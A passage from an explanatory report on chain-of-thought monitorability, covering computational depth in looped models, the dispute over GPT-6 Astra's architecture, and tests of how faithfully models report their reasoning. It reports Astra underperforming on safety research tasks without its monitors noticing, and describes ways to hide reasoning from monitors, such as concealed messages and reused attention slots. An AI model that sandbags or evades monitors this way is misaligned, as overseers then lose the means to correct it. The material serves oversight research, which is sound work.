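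Depth figures from the two papers are not comparable because the papers allow different gates. A gate in Sheffield and colleagues' circuits can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. The small network with depth 9 turns one number into one number, so a single such gate could replace it, reducing its depth to 1. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954, compared with 4,490 in the other paper. Neither figure is wrong, but a ratio between two models' depths is meaningful only if both were calculated under the same rules.

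Some depth is also unrelated to reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro rescales certain values with a procedure that repeats many small steps. The procedure runs twice in each of 61 layers and adds about 100 levels of depth each time, or about 12,200 in total. But it works on only 16 numbers at once and has no learned parameters, so the model can't use it to plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw that their measure counts these levels.

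### How depth grows in other designs

The table compares the designs, with figures from the worked case where the formula allows it.

| Design | How the depth grows | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | with the layers, and with the logarithm of width and text length | 5,160 |
| Looped model | also with the number of loops | 15,480 |
| Mamba-style recurrent layers | by a further logarithmic factor | moderately above 5,160 |
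| Recurrence that must run in order | with the number of tokens | more than 131,000 steps |
| Latent reasoning | with the number of vectors | 5.2 million for 1,000 vectors |
| Vector memory kept between conversations | without a limit set by layers, width or text length | none |

The two kinds of recurrence differ because Mamba's updates can be combined without knowing what is in the memory. Suppose one token halves the memory and adds 3, and the next halves it and adds 5. Together they divide the memory by four and add 6.5, whatever it contained. A circuit can merge the updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 131,072 updates take 17 rounds. This works only because each update depends on the layer's input and not on the memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis of recurrent networks, in which depth grows with every token, covers the general case, where updates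 can't be combined this way.

By this reasoning, the recurrent layers in current hybrids add some depth, but far less than latent reasoning would. Sheffield and colleagues find a higher depth per layer in Kimi K3, whose updates are harder to merge than Mamba's. They consider this somewhat concerning for monitoring, though probably less so than the same depth from extra ordinary layers. By their accounting, test-time training raises the depth per layer much more, because the model can store the results of late layers in its fast weights and later read them in early layers. They acknowledge that some of these designs could reasonably be classified differently.

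### Why hard reasoning might have to appear as text

Depth matters for safety because of an argument in Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes. They distinguish two reasons why a model might write down a harmful plan. It may simply tend to, in which case training could remove the habit. Or it may have to, because it can't carry out the plan otherwise. The argument for necessity has four premises:

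1. The most dangerous tasks require long serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before.
2. A network of limited depth cannot do that much serial computation in one pass.
3. Text is the only way for a result from the late layers to get back to the early ones.
4. The text means what it appears to mean.

If all four hold, anyone who reads the text can see at least part of the reasoning behind a dangerous action. Korbak and colleagues believe current models satisfy the last three by default but are less sure about the first.

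They think that tasks such as secretly copying a model's own weights to another computer probably require difficult reasoning, because the model has to plan ahead and avoid detection. But they call it an open question whether the most serious harms generally require it. As people trust AI systems with more important work, a harmful act may take less reasoning. For example, a model that already approves payments could approve a fraudulent one without a long plan.

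It is unclear how much depth such tasks need. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) collects several opinions. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed a threshold of 100,000 serial operations between words. He puts a single pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, which would allow 250 loops. At the worked case's 5,160 levels per pass, the same threshold would allow only 19 loops. His operations are evidently much larger than these levels, so his threshold can't be applied to the depths in either paper.

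Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that thresholds of this size offer much protection. Experts on circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is "*very low*". He calls a limit in the hundreds, which the post takes to mean layers, a "fake bound".

His objection applies to the second premise too. Complexity theorists widely believe, though they haven't proved, that shallow circuits can't solve some problems that a computer solves easily step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning under uncertainty as an example. But these results describe how depth must grow as problems get larger, and "shallow" there usually means a constant or a multiple of the logarithm of the input length. For 131,072 tokens the logarithm is 17, and the model in the worked case has 5,160 levels, about 300 times as many. The theory doesn't establish that this is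 too few for any particular plan.

Tasks that people do step by step may also have a solution with fewer sequential steps. Someone adding 1,000 numbers one at a time does 999 additions in a row, but a circuit that adds pairs in parallel needs only ten levels. Lam-Muir's small looped model reached the end of ten-fact chains in about four loops. A long written solution therefore doesn't prove that the problem required that many sequential steps.

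However, a deep network may make poor use of its depth. With 32 loops, Huginn applies 132 layers to each token, more than twice as many as Gemma 3 27B, but it solved only 4.9% of the GSM8K problems without written reasoning. An upper bound covers everything a network of that shape could compute with any weights, and a trained network may compute very little of it. A high bound is therefore only weak evidence that a model reasons at length without writing its reasoning down, although a low bound would be strong evidence that it can't.

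The third premise holds for ordinary transformers but can fail in looped models, even with few loops. Each loop's attention keys and values take up memory, and Geiping and colleagues describe saving some of it in Huginn by reusing storage slots. If a model runs ten loops per token but has only five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. The next token's first loop then reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop from that slot.

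A late result has now reached an early stage without becoming text. The next token can build on it for another five loops and pass it on in the same way, so over 1,000 tokens the chain could run through about 5,000 loops. The model still writes a token each time, but the tokens could be filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that sharing stored attention states between loops makes depth grow with the number of tokens. A statement that a model loops only a few times per token is therefore incomplete unless the developer also explains what later tokens can read. (OpenAI has described the depth of GPT-6 Astra only as within a factor of two of GPT-4's.)

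The last premise depends partly on how models are trained. They learn to predict human text, so the words in their reasoning should mean roughly what people mean by them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies in which models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor on tasks they couldn't do without writing it out. But they also cite theoretical work showing that a transformer can undetectably conceal messages in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that developers could train a model to do this. Low depth doesn't prevent this, because the hidden message still passes through tokens.

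One way to check for hidden content is to paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model still performs as well. If the model relied on anything other than the ordinary meaning of the words, paraphrasing should remove it. The test can give false alarms, because rewording can also lower performance when nothing is hidden, for instance by removing words that express doubt.

Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues point out that the written part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. For example, a model might write out a long and useful analysis of a company's network, then decide within a single pass what to do with it.

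### What models can do without writing

A direct way to test how much a model can work out without writing is to make it give its answer first. Researchers usually report the result as a *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model gets right 50% of the time. An earlier measurement by Redwood Research, limited to mathematics, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading Anthropic models had doubled every nine months. The measurement used the higher score if repeating the problem five times in the prompt helped a model.

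In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues extended this to a broad set of benchmarks, including puzzles, code and scientific questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Their median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

In September 2026 the same team tested GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a time horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. That would be about what the team had expected for 2030.

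However, the estimate depends on an awkward correction for tests that were too easy to show where Astra fails. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer benchmarks alone gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would solve none of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, it was 43 minutes. When the team dropped the benchmarks Astra had mastered instead of adding imaginary ones, it was 9 minutes.

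The preferred comparison in the post's appendix is a different one, based on the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate for Astra. Astra's median horizon on these is only 2 to 3 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. This comparison seems too pessimistic about Astra, because it leaves out the tasks on which Astra did best.

The raw scores are more convincing than any of the horizons. Astra used no reasoning tokens in these tests. In the n-hop task, which chains up to ten lookups that each depend on the previous result, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Astra scored 55% and GPT-5.5 scored 1%. On Sudoku, Astra scored only 31%, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5. These comparisons call for some caution because Astra received a different prompt, which told it to answer from "immediate recall", and answered each question once instead of eight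 times. The team doubts that this changed the scores much.

A horizon in minutes also can't be converted into depth, because it reflects how long people take, and a model may know an answer that a person would have to work out. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the *Think Fast* data from open models suggest that 1.3 times as many layers double the horizon. By that estimate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. But the author, who worked on the study, warns of several confounding factors. For example, deeper models tend to be larger, so other improvements may explain some of the gain. Repeating the same layers would probably help less than adding new ones.

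Models can improve with almost no additional depth. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as meaningless filler raised Astra's score in competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but the layers process these positions in parallel, so the longest chain of sequential steps hardly changes in an ordinary transformer. Opaque serial depth would therefore barely reflect this gain. The effect varied by task, and in a test of numerical questions about scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

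Tests without written reasoning can make the measured horizon too short, because a model that must answer at once may not use its full ability. Sheffield and colleagues give this as a reason to report depth as well. Researchers can train the model to do better on the tests, but the training may teach it an ability it didn't have before. The tests also require a finished model, whereas a developer can calculate depth while there is still time to choose another design.

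## The dispute over recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, a public dispute arose over how much OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work out without writing its reasoning down. A press report claimed that Astra is a looped model, and several safety researchers feared that its reasoning would be harder to monitor. OpenAI has since reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It does not seem to have confirmed that Astra is looped, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much any looping contributed to the difficulty.

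### What was reported and what OpenAI confirmed

On 1 September, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make the model reveal less of its "thinking". *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim to one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The source called the technique "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information's article also compared the technique to the design of Huginn and said that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible.

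Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses loops, and when Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to his post. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited how far it uses the looped design. This would confirm that Astra uses loops, but none of the statements Kahn quotes mentions them. Three months later, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

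Pachocki's statement reveals less about Astra's design than it seems to, partly because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 has 120 layers, a number the blog Astral Codex Ten uses purely for illustration, Astra could apply as many as 240 layers to each token. These could be 240 separate layers, or 40 separate layers plus a block of 20 that runs ten times. An earlier OpenAI model with 60 layers would also be within a factor of two of GPT-4, so Astra could be four times as deep as that model and the statement would still be true. Pachocki also didn't say whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer. The two can differ greatly if later tokens can read states from deep loops at earlier tokens.

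### Loops compared with extra layers

OpenAI's defenders argue that total depth matters, not how a developer achieves it. A 32-layer model run twice and a 64-layer model run once both apply 64 layers between one written token and the next, and nobody can read the hidden states of either. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* attributes this argument to a commentator called thebes. Its author suspects that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same weights restricts what it can compute.

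Astral Codex Ten applies the argument to a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model that runs 100 layers per token would have to write down some of the plan along the way, while one that runs 1,000 could finish the plan before writing any of it down, whether or not the layers repeat.

Raschka adds that a larger ordinary model also does more computation in its hidden states and may need fewer written steps. He also points out that looping doesn't suppress the chain of thought. A looped reasoning model still writes a token after each full pass, and those tokens can be reasoning, as they were when Huginn solved mathematics problems. Kahn is therefore wrong to write that the final answer is a looped model's only output in natural language.

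For a finished model with a fixed number of loops, this argument seems right to me as far as it concerns depth alone.

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris are more worried about future increases in depth. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, and Greenblatt worked there before moving to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. To make an ordinary model deeper, a company has to train a new one, and greater depth makes training slower and more expensive. A company might be able to make a looped model deeper by changing a single setting. Greenblatt calls this a "dial" that could be low now and turned up later. In the example above, raising the block from ten loops to 100 would increase the total from 240 layer applications to 2,040 without adding any weights.

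Huginn could make use of 64 loops after training, even though its training rarely reached that many. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* therefore accepts both arguments. It finds no reason to fear a looped model more than an ordinary model of equal depth, but expects that someone is much more likely to reach an extreme depth with loops than with ordinary layers.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also fear a race in which other companies copy and extend the design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might". According to Hashim, some critics believe that even a small step that weakens monitoring for the sake of performance breaks a norm. The norm has practical value. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that investigators relied on written reasoning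 to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

A race is likely only if extra loops improve models enough to justify the added compute, and the evidence on that is mixed. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B found that two passes gave the best trade-off and that further passes brought barely any gain. Loopie, a looped model from July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, also uses two. Ouro uses four, and Huginn's average of 32 remains the highest among the larger published models. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* describes these numbers as somewhat reassuring, but an AI model wrote its literature summary, and the author had not read most of the papers. All of these models are also probably far smaller than Astra.

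Astral Codex Ten explains that computing budgets also limit the number of loops. Each loop uses computation that could have gone to more written reasoning, so a company on a fixed computing budget should stop adding loops once extra tokens help more. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computation, which would make loops very attractive. But Nanbeige's second pass saves memory while nearly doubling the computation per token. Looping therefore saves computation only if the looped model can replace a much larger one, which nobody has shown publicly for a model of Astra's size.

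### Greenblatt's three questions

Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's statement about depth but asked for more information:

1. Is there an easy way to run Astra at much greater depth and get much better performance, perhaps after a little fine-tuning?
2. Is Astra's ability to reason without writing, or to get past a monitor, a large jump or above the earlier trend?
3. Does the design make it much more natural to increase depth massively in a future training run?

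OpenAI does not appear to have answered the question about running Astra at greater depth. We can't infer a general answer from published models either, since extra loops beyond the usual training range helped Huginn but not Ouro. The question about future training runs is also open. Low loop counts in recent models suggest that depth isn't the most natural thing to scale up, but a company with more computing power and better training methods might find otherwise.

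Only the question about a jump in ability has a partial answer. *Think Fast* tested Astra and GPT-5.5 without written reasoning, and Astra scored so much higher on chained lookups and abstract puzzles that a large jump seems likely.

An informal outside benchmark tests serial calculation more directly. A model is given a long list of simple operations on a few variables and must state the final value of one of them without writing out any reasoning. Astra could handle lists roughly four times as long as the next best OpenAI model. But on some of the long lists, Astra could predict the result from statistical patterns without doing every step. All models scored lower on new versions with operations that block the most obvious shortcuts, but Astra still led by about a factor of three.

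### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what the chain of thought contains.

OpenAI measured this control on more than 13,000 tasks that told the model to change its reasoning in some way. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra did so 60.9% of the time. High scores are undesirable because, as OpenAI explained in earlier work, a model that can change its reasoning when it is being monitored could appear safer in evaluations than it is.

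The 60.9% figure measures whether Astra can alter its reasoning, not how often it does so unprompted. This ability may also be less useful for evading monitors than it sounds. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests from a later OpenAI study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, and that its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at this in some tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is what one would expect from a model that still has to write out its harder reasoning.

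The system card also reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the monitor that raised these flags relied on the chain of thought, part of the drop could come from less incriminating text rather than better behaviour.

OpenAI's researchers later noticed that Astra, without any instructions to evade anything, did poor work on some safety research tasks, for example by abandoning solutions that worked. They then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Zvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this gap. In most of the original sessions, Astra's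 written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

This is a failure of monitoring, but it doesn't show that Astra made a plan in its hidden states. Marcus Williams, who described the work, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as dubious but doesn't openly refuse them. If so, there may have been no long chain of hidden reasoning, and a shallower model could have behaved the same way.

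### Whether the architecture caused the decline

In his September statement, Pachocki said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" and promised to write about them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote and which was published on 10 November, appears to be the promised explanation. It tracks two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control its chain of thought.

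Lower perplexity in the base model, before any further training, and "some architectural changes" improved models' ability to reason without writing. Models' control over their chain of thought increased with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models had generated. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

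OpenAI's list of causes therefore includes architecture. This doesn't contradict Pachocki, who claimed only that monitoring would be getting weaker even without architectural changes. It also doesn't show that loops affected Astra, since "some architectural changes" could refer to other features.

The rise in control from 16.1% to 60.9% is weak evidence against the architecture. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning and model-generated data are the more likely causes, and both could have had the same effect in a model without loops.

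The scores without written reasoning are more relevant, because extra depth should help most when a model can't write anything down. But a better base model would also raise them. draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning, and adds that architectural improvements can increase this ability further. An unusually large jump is therefore equally consistent with greater depth and with an unusually large improvement in the base model. The benchmark of long calculations is somewhat more specific to depth, but the models it compares also differ in many other ways.

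Pachocki's factor of two doesn't rule out a large effect, because the *Think Fast* data suggest that time horizons grow much faster than layer counts, at least for ordinary layers. Evading a monitor seems to depend less on depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a calculation by Joey Yudelson, who estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage. He derived this from time horizons, so it is also uncertain.

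To separate the causes, OpenAI could train two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, until they had the same perplexity. If the looped model then did better without written reasoning, the loops would be the likely reason. Running Astra with fewer loops would be quicker, but the results would be harder to interpret because the model may work badly at a depth it wasn't trained at.

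### Proposals to publish depth

Before Astra, Korbak and colleagues recommended in a 2025 paper that developers consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the paper and that it asked developers to report changes of this kind.

Sheffield and colleagues support Redwood Research's call for companies to publish how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. They argue that depth is easier to determine than monitorability, because a monitorability score depends on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they push the model. They also want companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one. The shallower model could learn skills it would not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary text, and its depth would not reveal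 this.

Pachocki's statement already disclosed depth, but very incompletely. To address Greenblatt's concern, OpenAI would have to define the measure of depth, give the number of loops in training and in use, and report how performance changes as that number increases. It would also have to explain which hidden states the model can use when processing later tokens.

Opaque serial depth doesn't measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI links to greater control over the chain of thought, so even a precise figure would miss part of what changed in Astra. Sheffield and colleagues therefore present depth only as a complement to direct tests. draganover wants all leading laboratories to publish how their models' time horizons without written reasoning relate to perplexity, as OpenAI has done. This would cover improvements from any source, but only once a model exists to test.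 Kokotajlo thinks an industry standard needs "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will, and has urged Pachocki to lead work on one.

Outsiders need a way to check what a company says about its model, even if the company may be unwilling to publish the architecture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can receive model checkpoints, source code and technical documentation where an evaluation requires them. With that access, an assessor could probably confirm a loop count without revealing the rest of the design. But the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, which could well include details of the architecture, from its published reports.

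## What a model can say about its own reasoning

Outside assessors may get to inspect a model's code and checkpoints, but someone whose loan application a model rejected will usually get only text. This text may be reasoning the model wrote before answering, an explanation it wrote when asked afterwards, or a description that a second model produced from the first one's hidden states. All three can contain useful information, but none reliably shows what caused the answer. We found no published test of whether a model can report how many loops it ran or which experts it used.

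### When there is any written reasoning

Hybrid reasoning models can answer with or without written reasoning. They became widely known in February 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Alibaba's Qwen3 brought the design to open models two months later. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers usually add a control token to the prompt and fine-tune the model to respond to it. The switch is therefore part of the input, and it doesn't always work fully. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that on the math test MATH500, Qwen3-8B still produced 113 tokens that signal reflection with thinking turned off, and on the science test GPQA-Diamond it produced 196. An older Qwen model without a thinking mode produced none, so some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning had evidently moved into the answer.

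Many models now let users choose how much reasoning effort to apply, instead of only turning reasoning on or off. *Exstill* (2026) lists effort settings from "none" to "max" for OpenAI's reasoning models and from "low" to "max" for Claude. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the model writes about 2.5 times as many tokens.

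The system can also choose the reasoning mode or the model itself. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), a model learns to emit a token that selects one of three reasoning modes. The token is a readable record of the choice, but not of the reason for it. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, made model routers familiar by sending some ChatGPT queries to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. *IntroLM* (2026) describes a router that uses the model's own hidden states. While reading the prompt, the model uses extra tokens at the end to estimate how likely it is to answer correctly, and the system can send prompts with a low estimate to a larger model.

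There may be little to explain in a router's decision. *Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* concludes that adaptive systems are most credible when the signal they use takes far less computation than it saves. A good router therefore does little computation, and the model that answers need not receive any record of it.

Users of closed models often see only a summary of the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning mentions an applicant's religion once in 2,000 words and the summary leaves it out, the user can't tell whether the reasoning mentioned it. Experiments on complete reasoning therefore don't show how reliable the summaries are.

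### What written reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that something in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Both groups chose the cues in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for them. A language model reads a few sample inputs and proposes factors that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone. The method then generates two versions of each input that differ in one factor. The researchers count a factor as an unverbalized bias if the decisions differ significantly between the two versions and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

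The study tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. With Claude Sonnet 4, a single sentence about religious affiliation flipped some loan decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more approvals in 2,500. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair of applications, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the applicant, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved the applicant.

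The 12.4% may make the reasoning look worse than it was, because some decisions may flip by chance, and accurate reasoning would not cite religion for those. Suppose 150 decisions flipped in favour of the minority religion and 58 flipped the other way. The difference is 92, so the other 116 flips could be noise. Even if every mention of religion fell on one of the 92, the reasoning would have cited religion in only about 28% of them.

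An explanation can also be misleading when it does mention a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it dismissed them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts this as citing the factor. If the factor did influence the decision, dismissing it is as unfaithful as not mentioning it.

Training a model to reason doesn't seem to prevent unverbalized biases. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number in the loan decisions of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and an ordinary model from the same family. But written reasoning can change the decision. The same study found hiring biases of 3–5 points, while an earlier study of the same résumés found biases of 6–12 points and also found that written reasoning reduces bias. A hybrid model may therefore reach a decision for somewhat different reasons with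 and without written reasoning.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B evaluate sources, with thinking on and off. In both modes, all four models treated sources with specious numbers about as favourably as sources with plausible ones. The paper concludes that this weakness is present before the reasoning begins and that the reasoning doesn't correct it. If so, a long, careful-looking evaluation of a source may add little to the judgement the model would have made without reasoning.

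Longer reasoning may reveal more. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applied eight methods that change how Qwen3-4B reasons. The model mentioned the planted cue more often when its outputs were longer, with a correlation of 0.629. But if each method contributes one data point, this correlation could be due to chance.

Newer evaluations measure whether a monitor can use the reasoning, even if the reasoning isn't a complete explanation. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses three types of evaluation that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. In these, a monitor reads the reasoning and tries to detect an outside influence on the answer, find the steps needed to solve the task, or predict a property of the final response. Some of the scores are the geometric mean of two rates, the share of problem cases the monitor flags and the share of harmless cases it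 clears. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores 0, and one that flags 90% of the problem cases but clears only 40% of the harmless ones scores $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

The most direct test for adaptive computation varies the number of loops in one model. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran the reasoning versions of Ouro with 4, 6 and 8 loops. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer as the user's guess. A monitor then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on it. Since the model may solve some questions without help, they first estimate what share of the correct answers the guess produced:

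$$R = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{guess}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no guess})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{guess})}$$

The score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by $R$ and capped at 1. For example, if the guess raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, it accounts for half of the correct answers, so $R = 0.5$. A monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers then scores $0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6$.

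When the prompt told the smaller Ouro to conceal what influenced it, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable. Changes in the model's success rate didn't explain the declines.

This is some evidence that extra depth can make reasoning less revealing, at least when the model is told to hide something. But Ouro was trained with four loops, so a model trained with eight might behave differently. Wang and colleagues found no sign that looped models are generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although differences in training data make that comparison less reliable.

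### An explanation asked for afterwards

When a user asks "Why did you reject this loan application?", the model runs again on the conversation so far. It can read the application and its own decision, and its attention layers may still have access to keys and values from the first answer, which contain some information about the earlier hidden states. But the text doesn't show which experts ran or how many loops the model completed before it stopped. Even less information is available if the system has removed the earlier reasoning from the prompt or a router sends the follow-up question to another model. The model can still write a good explanation, because it can work out which facts usually matter in a loan decision.

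*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that some self-reports count as introspection in a minimal sense, because the model reasons about its own state before reporting it. But if that reasoning relies only on the visible text, an outside reader could reach the same conclusion.

Researchers test whether models have any further access by changing something inside a model and asking it about the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a model's hidden states. The model sometimes reported that something unusual had happened, and occasionally named the concept. In 100 control trials without an added vector, the production models he tested never falsely reported one. Other groups have since found that models detect a change much more reliably than they identify it, and that the added vector can simply make them more likely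 to say yes.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a larger test on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered one part of the computation at a time, such as an attention head or the hidden state at one layer, and asked the model whether anything had changed. He also asked this when he had altered nothing. He reports the results as AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen altered run a higher score than an unaltered one, with ties counted as half. A model that always reports a change therefore has an AUROC of only 0.5, even though it never misses one.

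The models scored 0.5007, no better than guessing. But in two of them, a linear probe on the hidden states detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Ferrara concludes that the models fail to express information that their hidden states contain. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident after a real change, with an AUROC of 0.647. A model fine-tuned to report such changes reached almost 1.0, so the ability can be trained.

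These results cover small models and artificial changes, which a model has no obvious reason to learn to report in ordinary training. Larger models can do more in some cases. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, injected concepts such as "lightning" into Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it read a prompt. The model named the injected concept in most trials. But the researchers had already written into the model's answer that it noticed something, so the experiment tests whether the model can name a concept, not whether it notices one unprompted.

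No model in these experiments was asked about its own mode, effort, loop count or experts. A correct answer about effort might prove little. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces a prompt template for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that contains the effort level as ordinary text, for example 75 on a scale from 1 to 100. The model could report this number by reading the prompt. Its answer would also tell us only what setting it received, not how much computation it used.

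A model's choice of experts contains information about how it reasons. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) finds that an observer with access to the routing can tell what kind of reasoning a model is doing, and that the associations between behaviours and experts recur across six datasets. But the model itself may have no way to put this information into words.

Ferrara's method could probably show whether a model can report how many loops it used. Researchers could run Ouro with two or four loops on the same prompts, ask it how many it had used, and compare its accuracy with that of another model that sees only the text. They would need the comparison because two loops might produce worse writing, and Ouro could then infer the number from the text alone.

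### Descriptions decoded from hidden states

A trained decoder avoids asking the model about itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build natural language autoencoders from two copies of the model they want to explain, one to describe a hidden state and one to rebuild the state from the description. They first train them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then reward the first network when the second rebuilds the state accurately. They measure this accuracy as

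$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt state and $\bar{h}$ the average state. Their decoders reached 0.6–0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what someone would get by always guessing the average.

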